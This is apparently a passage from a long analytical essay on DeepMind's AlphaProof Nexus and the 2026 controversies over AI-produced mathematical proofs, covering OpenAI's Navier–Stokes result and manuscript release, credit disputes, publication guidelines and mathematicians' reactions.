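Unfinished proofs help only if their subgoals are easier or more revealing than the original problem. A mathematician would learn little from the failed Erdős sketches that restated the problem in a single unproved step or relied on invented theorems. The paper describes one specific benefit of unfinished proofs, the simplified graph conjectures. It includes no survey of the collaborators, no count of the failed attempts they found useful, and no case where a sketch wasted someone's time.

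The successes are also hard to generalize from because the team chose which problems to try and which projects to describe. Algebraic geometry is the only field for which the paper says how many problems the agent attempted. The paper doesn't report how much time the mathematicians spent on any of the projects, or how far they would have got with an ordinary language model and a Lean compiler.

Most of the accounts come from people with a stake in the work. Bérczi co-authored the AlphaProof Nexus paper, and three of the quantum optics paper's six authors work at Google DeepMind. Lean has checked the proofs, but claims about how much the system helped its users depend on these accounts. Outside mathematicians can't test those claims while DeepMind keeps the system private.

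## The dispute over AI proofs when the paper appeared

When *Science* published the AlphaProof Nexus paper on 8 October 2026, mathematicians were already arguing about AI companies that prove theorems with systems that nobody outside the companies can use. Most of the anger was about OpenAI. On 8 September it had published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On 6 October it released 722 more manuscripts.

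The unease goes back at least to May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture. DeepMind's preprint appeared the same month. Mathematicians then published the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines for using AI ethically and transparently. It has more than 2,300 signatories, according to The Washington Post.

### What the prize question asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid, relating its acceleration to pressure, viscosity (internal friction) and outside forces such as gravity. The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. A real fluid can't do this, so a blowup would mean the equations no longer describe the fluid.

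In the official description on the Clay institute's website, Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim | After OpenAI's proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth | Open |
| B | Repeating in every direction | None | Same as A | Open |
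| C | Unbounded | Allowed, if smooth | For some smooth start and force, no flow stays smooth | Proved |
| D | Repeating in every direction | Allowed, if smooth | Same as C | Proved |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves C and D. The prize question as officially worded requires a proof of only one statement, so either proof fully answers it. But neither shows whether a blowup can happen without a force, because C is not the opposite of A. Every unforced flow might stay smooth even though a carefully designed force can make another flow blow up.

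Without a force, the starting state determines how the flow develops. Adding one gives mathematicians more freedom, because they can design the whole flow first and then calculate the force that would produce it. But a flow with infinite speed normally needs an infinite force, and Fefferman allows only a smooth one. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin. Some terms in its equations grow without limit, but they cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

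The mathematicians Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren have rewritten the proof for human readers in two papers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) constructs the main flow, which leaves behind a stress that becomes infinite. The companion paper, *Part II*, cancels this stress with localized, oscillating pulses. A pulse that alternates between velocities of +1 and −1 has an average velocity of zero, but it can still counteract the stress because the momentum it transports depends on the square of the velocity, which is always 1.

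Many specialists care more about the unforced question. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett reports that the mathematician Luis Silvestre considers the main problem still open, although the Clay problem is settled. Howlett adds that on 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to the unforced case. Diego Córdoba, who developed the forcing approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, defends using a force because every known fluid is subject to one. According to Howlett, however, the force in OpenAI's proof is unlike anything in nature.

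Accounts that describe the prize problem as solved, such as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, are therefore correct about the official question. The result can also fairly be called a special case of the broader question about fluids. Similarly, a valid Lean proof for Erdős problem 741(i) answered the question as written but not the one Erdős probably meant. Fefferman, however, chose the prize problem's wording deliberately to give solvers some leeway.

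OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* allow an award only if at least two years have passed since the solution's publication and mathematicians generally accept the proof.

### Whether unpublished work helped OpenAI

According to OpenAI, the project began on 1 September, when its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones, assigning statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups and C and D to others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once, while DeepMind's full-featured agent normally has ten provers. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

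The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had been working on closely related questions with AI tools, including OpenAI's. On 7 September they published a proof that a frictionless fluid can blow up under an outside force. OpenAI announced its result the next day.

According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning about their work and method. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour prompted its project and that it later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. But it denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before publication.

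The more serious worry was that OpenAI's model had learned from drafts the two had entered into OpenAI's products. Buckmaster said he didn't know whether this had happened. OpenAI says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

The similarity between the two approaches is weak evidence of a leak. Martínez-Zoroa told Howlett that most other groups were working on the problem without a force, so OpenAI's choice of route might look suspicious. But he, Córdoba and Fan Zheng had already published a closely related strategy, and OpenAI's agents could have found the idea in the saved copy of the internet they were able to search. OpenAI's paper cites their work, as the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes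 announcement* (2026) points out.

OpenAI also argues that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. Its agents had shown along the way that a frictionless fluid can blow up without any force, a different result from the one Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved. The difference makes direct copying less likely, but a model can learn a useful technique from a draft and apply it to another problem. Someone would have to examine OpenAI's training data to rule that out.

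Whatever happened in this case, mathematicians now have a reason to hesitate before typing a promising idea into a company's model. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) calls this a core question of trust for AI-assisted science. The European Mathematical Society celebrated the result as a milestone, but said questions of credit remained and that the use of a private model was a major problem for open science.

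### What mathematicians asked of AI companies

OpenAI announced in a post of 21 September, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the same model had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but it did not release the solutions. Mathematicians working on similar problems had to worry that OpenAI might already have solved theirs.

OpenAI said it was working with a new Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. According to AGMAI, OpenAI had approached some of the members about an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that OpenAI approached them in response to a protest statement, *A Severe Misalignment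 of AI in Mathematics*. He adds that the members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from the usual confidentiality.

AGMAI consulted mathematicians, received more than 600 replies and published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. It first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. The remaining recommendations are for companies that do so anyway.

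They start from the norm that mathematicians understand the argument in a paper they publish, have verified it themselves and take responsibility for it. Mathematicians usually also explain important results at seminars and answer questions. Someone who prompts an AI model for a proof may not be able to do any of this.

When nobody understands a proof yet, AGMAI wants the company to search the literature, credit earlier ideas and have a model rewrite the argument in normal mathematical style. The company should also publish:

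- the model's name, the prompts and a summary of its reasoning
- the time taken and the estimated cost
- a formal proof where possible, or a clear statement of what remains unformalized
- how it chose the problems, and how many of similar difficulty its models failed to solve.

AGMAI asks for the papers to go into a repository that no AI company controls. It also asks companies not to use mathematical results as marketing, and to help fund the work of understanding them without directing that work. It says companies that have produced significant results should release them responsibly as soon as possible.

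### The 722 manuscripts

A week later, OpenAI announced its second release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 manuscripts, covering 372 families of results from almost every area of mathematics. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI maths release*, OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

That is a success rate of about 9 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for DeepMind's Erdős run. But according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI described only 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved, which lowers its rate to about 6 percent. The problems and models also differed, so these rates don't show which system was better.

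The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this would cost between $100 and $1,000. DeepMind's cost of a few hundred dollars for each successful Erdős proof falls within that range.

Some of the results were far more important than anything AlphaProof Nexus had proved. In one, OpenAI's model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, so the result means that the number of primes up to x differs from the standard prediction by at most roughly x^(7/8). Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says in The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that one of the proofs in the release would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal".

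By 8 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Of the remaining 719, it had formalized the main results of 300 in Lean, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of an article in The Verge. OpenAI had warned that some of the unformalized results could have problems.

A mistake in one informal proof can also invalidate proofs that rely on it. The model answered a rational version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so it fails if either is wrong.

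Lean reduces what people have to check, but someone still has to read the formal statements. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. An error in the statement about the zeta function would be easy to spot, because the statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition. A statement that needs many new definitions takes much longer to check.

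### Why mathematicians protested

The day after the release of more than 700 files, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) published a protest calling the release "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association also accused the company of ignoring AGMAI's request not to test advanced problems on private models.

That accusation was accurate. OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice but defended continued testing on its internal models. According to Constantin, AGMAI had warned that such testing risks creating "a two-tier system" in which AI companies leave other researchers behind.

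Another complaint was the amount of checking the papers would need. If the 419 manuscripts without formal proofs each needed three referees, as the First Proof problems did, they would require more than 1,200 reports. OpenAI could produce the papers in a few weeks, but the experts who can referee them have other work and did not ask for the papers.

Formal verification doesn't make a proof readable. The release included a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for many years, tried to read it on the night of the release. Her comments appear in her husband's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from AI. She also said that its citations were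 often irrelevant and that it used earlier work without explaining how it got around known obstacles.

Readers can be confident that the conjecture is true, but they still have to work out why. Lei and Ren did this for the Navier–Stokes proof. They called OpenAI's result a major advance and said they had made no original mathematical contribution. Under AGMAI's recommendations, OpenAI should at least help to pay for work like theirs.

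AGMAI's request about marketing is also relevant to how OpenAI presented its results. In its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI had described them as a way to inform the world about the pace of AI progress and what to expect from future models. OpenAI could reasonably consider that useful to the public, but the announcement also advertised a model that nobody outside the company could try.

### How OpenAI and its defenders replied

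OpenAI mainly argued that it has to test its internal models on mathematics and science to build better tools for researchers. It said it was working to release the model behind the results. It also promised more formal proofs, better citations and clearer writing in future releases, and said it would fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI.

The release met some of AGMAI's requests. OpenAI reported how many problems it had tried and the average computing used, and it kept earlier versions of the papers public. But Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten proofs, and the papers were in OpenAI's own GitHub repository. OpenAI said it was exploring alternatives run by the mathematical community.

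Aaronson, a computer scientist, rejected the idea that AI companies should leave open problems alone. He argued that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem and that the protesters had not explained how the public would benefit if companies refrained. He also argued that a ban would be impossible to enforce once ordinary subscribers had similar models. He still wanted mathematicians to push the companies to behave better, and he thought people would find uses for the results once they understood the ideas.

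His argument is a good answer to the complaint that nobody asked for the proofs, but a weaker one to complaints about how OpenAI published them. A company can work on any problem it likes and still write clearly, cite earlier work and publish its prompts. AGMAI's position on the release is closer to OpenAI's than the protest suggests. The group objected to the private testing, but once the results existed, it wanted them published as soon as possible.

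### DeepMind's way of publishing compared with OpenAI's

| | AlphaProof Nexus | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | After the preprint, before publication in *Science* | None before release | None before release |
| Time to release | About three months from the Erdős run to the preprint | Three days | Less than six weeks after the model's training began |
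| Readable proofs | Prose versions of all nine Erdős proofs and two of the 44 OEIS proofs | Prose version, later rewritten by Lei and Ren | Prose papers, at least some very hard to read |
| Checked statements | Experts compared each solved statement with the original problem | Formal proof of official statements C and D | Formal proofs for about 42 percent, with no confirmed match to the original problems by 10 October |
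| Credit to earlier work | Some important links came to light only after release | Cites the forcing strategy and recognises Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority for their result | Uneven, with better citations promised |
| Access | Gemini is public, but the full system is private | Private model | Private model |

DeepMind's clearest advantage in the comparison is its checking. It formalized every proof it counted, had people review the statements and reported how many problems it failed to solve. DeepMind also published its prompts, and Meta's h1 team could test a similar design with the same Gemini model, while nobody outside OpenAI could do that with OpenAI's internal model.

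DeepMind's preprint and proofs had been public since May, though, so it shouldn't be credited with waiting for peer review. Until October, the proofs had the same status as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, checked in Lean but not approved by a journal. DeepMind's approach was not a response to the dispute either, since it had posted the preprint more than three months before OpenAI's announcement.

DeepMind also falls short of some of AGMAI's recommendations. It keeps the proofs in its own repository, where six of the OEIS proofs appear to be missing, and its literature search missed the earlier work behind Erdős problem 846.

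OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, was much closer to DeepMind's practice than OpenAI's October release was. People worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts, and each result came with a Lean proof. With ten results, people could work on every manuscript, which would have been far harder with 722.

DeepMind also attracted less anger partly because its results were fewer and less important. Many of the questions that AlphaProof Nexus settled had received little attention, whereas OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including some on problems to which mathematicians had devoted much of their careers. More careful publication would have made OpenAI's proofs easier to check and read, but OpenAI would still have solved the problem that Moshkovitz had hoped to solve herself.

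## How mathematicians and other experts judged the work

*Science* published a commentary alongside the AlphaProof Nexus paper on 8 October. According to Zhang, the commentary's main point was that the era of AI in research-level mathematics had arrived. Few mathematicians would have disputed that by October, a month after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. But the claim is about the whole field, and OpenAI's results alone would have justified it.

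Two services that collect scientists' reactions for journalists published comments on the system itself the same evening. The Science Media Center Germany asked three mathematicians: Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich, Andreas Thom and Thomas Nikolaus. According to the centre's summary, they said that AI's progress is clear, that current systems cannot replace people, and that researchers should think about data protection. Its Spanish counterpart, SMC España, published *Diseñan AlphaProof Nexus, una nueva herramienta de IA para abordar demostraciones matemáticas* (2026), which includes comments from Pablo Haya Coll, who heads a language-processing group in Madrid, and Josep Curto, who directs a master's programme in business intelligence and big data.

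These experts lacked the expertise to judge individual proofs. Schmitt says he is not an expert in the proofs' fields and is giving his impression of how other mathematicians reacted. Haya and Curto work on language and data.

Lean has checked that the proofs are correct, so experts do not need to judge that. *From Solvers to Research* points out that a checked proof still leaves open whether the result is new and whether it matters. The most useful comments on novelty were specific ones that anybody could look up, such as the remark on Bloom's website that the answer to problem 846 follows from a 2024 paper. Importance is harder to establish because it depends largely on what mathematicians care about. A well-informed impression of their reaction is therefore evidence of importance, even from someone who has not studied the proofs.

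### Small questions, some of them only partly answered

Schmitt sorts the results into three groups. Some made real progress on small questions that human researchers had tried and failed to answer. Others were only partial answers. The rest were similar to published work that nobody had realised could solve the problem.

The Erdős proofs support his assessment. Problem 125 is the clearest case of real progress. The answers to problems 12 and 138 are only partial, and those to problems 12 and 846 closely resemble published work.

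Calling the results "small" is also fair. Apart from the answer to problem 125, which rules out one version of a broader conjecture, they have few known consequences for other questions. According to the German centre's introduction, DeepMind's team says the system does well in combinatorics and number theory because those fields have a large literature and their problems split easily into smaller tasks. The team considers it unrealistic, for now, to expect AlphaProof Nexus to solve problems that require new theories.

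*Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific discovery, is more favorable and presents AlphaProof Nexus as an important illustration of how quickly AI is improving at mathematics. This view is compatible with Schmitt's, because nine small answers can add little to mathematics and still show a lot about what AI can do. A year earlier, a system that solved open problems unaided and supplied a checked proof of each would have been remarkable whatever the problems were.

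Curto warns that headlines about problems "stuck for decades" make it easy to believe that progress is inevitable. He has a point about the headlines, since a problem can stay open for 56 years either because it is hard or because hardly anyone has tried to solve it.

### The larger results of 2026

Schmitt thinks that the work was an interesting data point in May, but that its results are much less relevant than the proofs OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year.

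In May, the same month as DeepMind's preprint, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's proposal that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that Timothy Gowers judged the result to meet the standard of the strongest mathematical journals. The model's construction also surprised specialists. AlphaProof Nexus therefore did not produce that month's most important AI proof about an Erdős problem.

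OpenAI followed in August with ten results in fields including geometry, cryptography and coding theory, according to Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* The Navier–Stokes proof came in September and the 722 manuscripts in October.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude, the company's language model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their subject. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the announcement as four pages on Alpöge's website, with a formal proof of 17 million lines of Lean.

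The Riemann hypothesis is about the same zeros as OpenAI's October result, which showed that none has a real part above 7/8. Alpöge's proof lowers that limit to 1/2, the lowest possible value. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes up to 10²⁰. The October result allows the standard prediction of that number to be wrong by roughly 3 × 10¹⁷, and the Riemann hypothesis reduces the possible error to roughly 10¹⁰.

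Schmitt made his comparison six weeks before this proof, and the gap has widened since. Laura Schmitt (2026) interviewed three mathematicians at the University of Vienna for *Macht KI bald Mathematik ohne Menschen?*. They agreed that mathematics had changed permanently, but that it consists of more than solving problems. One of them, Nathanaël Berestycki, called the change a tipping point.

DeepMind was not the first to use AI on Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* mentions that GPT-5.2 Pro had already helped to solve problem 281. Progress since May is harder to see on these problems. Newer systems have solved more of them, but h1 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on only about 3 percent of the open problems they tried, about the same rate as AlphaProof Nexus. The lists of problems differ too much for a proper comparison, but these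 figures suggest that the remaining problems are getting harder about as fast as the systems are getting better.

### What outsiders can use and rebuild

Haya and Schmitt seem to contradict each other about whether AlphaProof Nexus is open. Haya praises it as an open architecture and says its main value is as a method for systematically producing mathematical discoveries, something the leading AI labs had almost monopolized until now. Schmitt says outsiders cannot use the system.

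Schmitt is right about the system as DeepMind ran it. Haya's description fits some of its parts:

| Part | What outsiders have |
|---|---|
| Lean proofs | All nine for the Erdős statements, and 38 of the 44 for OEIS conjectures by Adamczewski's count |
| Prose proofs | All nine for the Erdős statements, and two for OEIS conjectures |
| Prompts | Published |
| Rating and selection rules | Described in the paper, with formulas and constants |
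| Lean, Mathlib and SafeVerify | Free to download and inspect |
| Gemini | Available for a fee, but the model itself is private |
| AlphaProof | Training method published in *Nature*, but the trained prover is part of the private system |
| The complete AlphaProof Nexus program | Private |

An outside team could rebuild the basic agent. It would have to write the program that passes files and error messages between Gemini and Lean, but that program is simple compared with the rest of the system. Meta's h1 shows that a team outside Google can get similar results, although it is not an exact replication.

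To reproduce the full-featured agent, an outside team could rebuild the shared pool and the ratings from the paper, but it would have to train its own replacement for AlphaProof. Without one, the evolutionary search usually does worse than the basic agent. The team would therefore do better to copy the basic agent, which is also the version it can copy most completely.

An outside group could not repeat DeepMind's two large runs, which used the full-featured agent. It could try the basic agent on all 353 Erdős statements, but that would probably cost a six-figure sum and would depend on Google continuing to offer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The run would also not produce the same proofs, because Gemini's output is partly random.

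Haya's remark about a monopoly is an odd description of this paper, since Google DeepMind is one of the leading labs. Adamczewski's OEIS Open supports the remark better, because Epoch AI could test a model on the full set of conjectures for no more than $24,600. So a small group can do this kind of mathematics, but it still has to buy the model from a large company.

Private systems also raise the question of what happens to the ideas mathematicians put into them. Thom and Nikolaus have addressed this separately from their comments on the paper, through AI.MATH, an initiative they started with Claudia Alfes of Bielefeld University. It published two draft position papers in November. According to Uni Bielefeld's *Mathematik-Initiative entwirft Leitlinien für KI-Einsatz* (2026), under the draft on research, mathematicians should disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the correctness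 of their results, which others must be able to check independently, whatever tool produced them. The draft would also forbid AI providers from using researchers' unpublished ideas to beat them to a result, under binding rules that outsiders can verify.

AlphaProof Nexus does well on independent checking because anyone can run the published Lean proofs. The rule about unpublished ideas is also relevant, because while the system is private, a mathematician who wants to try it on a new problem has to take the problem to DeepMind.

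### What people learn from trying

Haya's main reservation, which he takes from Terence Tao, is that AI companies want to solve as many problems as possible to show what their technology can do, while mathematicians want to understand mathematics better. Mathematicians learn a good deal while trying to solve a problem, and Tao considers that knowledge as valuable as the proof. If an AI system supplies the proof first, mathematicians never gain some of that knowledge.

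Problem 125 illustrates his point. Hasler and Melfi did not settle it, but their work produced a limit on how sparse the sums can get, which the agent's proof does not provide. If an AI system had answered the question before they started, they might never have looked for that limit.

DeepMind's team is more optimistic, and points to collaborators who learned even from the agent's failed attempts, as in the work on graph reconstruction.

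Both views can be right because they concern different people. DeepMind's collaborators had chosen their problems and kept working on them, so the agent's attempts added to what they knew. Tao is worried about the people who no longer try a problem because a machine has already solved it. They lose very little when the problem is an OEIS conjecture that nobody was working on, so his concern applies only weakly to much of what AlphaProof Nexus proved. It is a much stronger objection to the results on famous problems.

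People may also approach proofs differently from AI. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares proofs by the earlier results they cite. Across several runs and models, the citations in AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to those in human proofs. AI and human proofs were more likely to differ where the proof was more complex. A mathematician reading an AI proof may therefore find an approach that people would have missed. But if people stopped working on open problems, the approaches that AI tends not to take might go unexplored.

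### From the first proof to the right one

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that mathematicians can verify a result without understanding why it is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day, but nobody has read all 17 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Nobody can yet tell whether the proof contains a new theory or a vast number of known techniques. McBurnett had earlier downloaded every Lean proof in OpenAI's October release and checked them all on his own computer, though he admits he didn't understand any of them.

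AlphaProof Nexus's proofs are far easier to understand. Schmitt calls their presentation exemplary because DeepMind published prose versions as well as the Lean code. A mathematician can read all nine Erdős proofs in a day or two and see why each answer is correct.

McBurnett quotes a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in which Tao asked mathematicians to care less about being first with a proof and more about what he calls proof digestion. That includes explaining a proof, refereeing it and eventually finding the form in which people will remember it. He calls this last step giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

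The agent's solution to problem 12 answers the question, but it contains unnecessary patterns and is clearly a first proof. Someone who wants to understand the result could replace it with the simpler construction.

The 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard in October took a similar view. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the construction of formal libraries that others can reuse. By that standard, a Lean file that proves one theorem is only a start, because its helper lemmas may be of no use to anyone else until a person has picked out the general ones and rewritten them.

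### Whether to leave problems for people

Schmitt opposes keeping some problems away from AI to preserve the value people get from trying to solve them. He regards mathematical questions as common property that mathematicians should not reserve for themselves. He knows that others fear a badly written solution could hold mathematics back, but he expects future models to develop good ideas, open up new areas and write clearly. He concedes that current models are not very strong at any of these.

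András Juhász of Oxford reaches a similar conclusion in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but doesn't want to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Aaronson responds more bluntly to the complaint that nobody had asked for OpenAI's proofs, imagining G. H. Hardy making the same objection to Ramanujan.

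They are right that nobody owns an open problem, but this doesn't answer Tao's question of how mathematicians can go on learning when they are no longer the first to find the proofs. Schmitt's answer depends on a forecast that models will learn to explain their proofs well. If they do, people will at least be able to learn from reading the proofs, though that is not the same as working something out themselves.

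Aaronson also has a practical reason for wanting people to understand the results. He knows of no direct applications for the proofs in OpenAI's October release, but he is confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do new things with them, some of practical value. The alternative, he says, is to let AI do the understanding and applying too.

The obstacle is that universities mostly reward new theorems. Schmitt points out that submissions to the preprint server arXiv have roughly doubled in two years, partly because AI makes it quick to prove and write up new results, and that the server now accepts only two papers a month from each person. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, note that language models can produce a decent result within an hour. They want departments to judge people less by their papers and more by talks, discussions and oral examinations,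 which soon show whether someone understands the subject. The Harvard report also recommends that universities change what they reward.

Such changes would also affect the follow-up to DeepMind's work. Someone who published the simpler solution to problem 12 today would probably get little credit for explaining the answer to a question that a machine had already settled.
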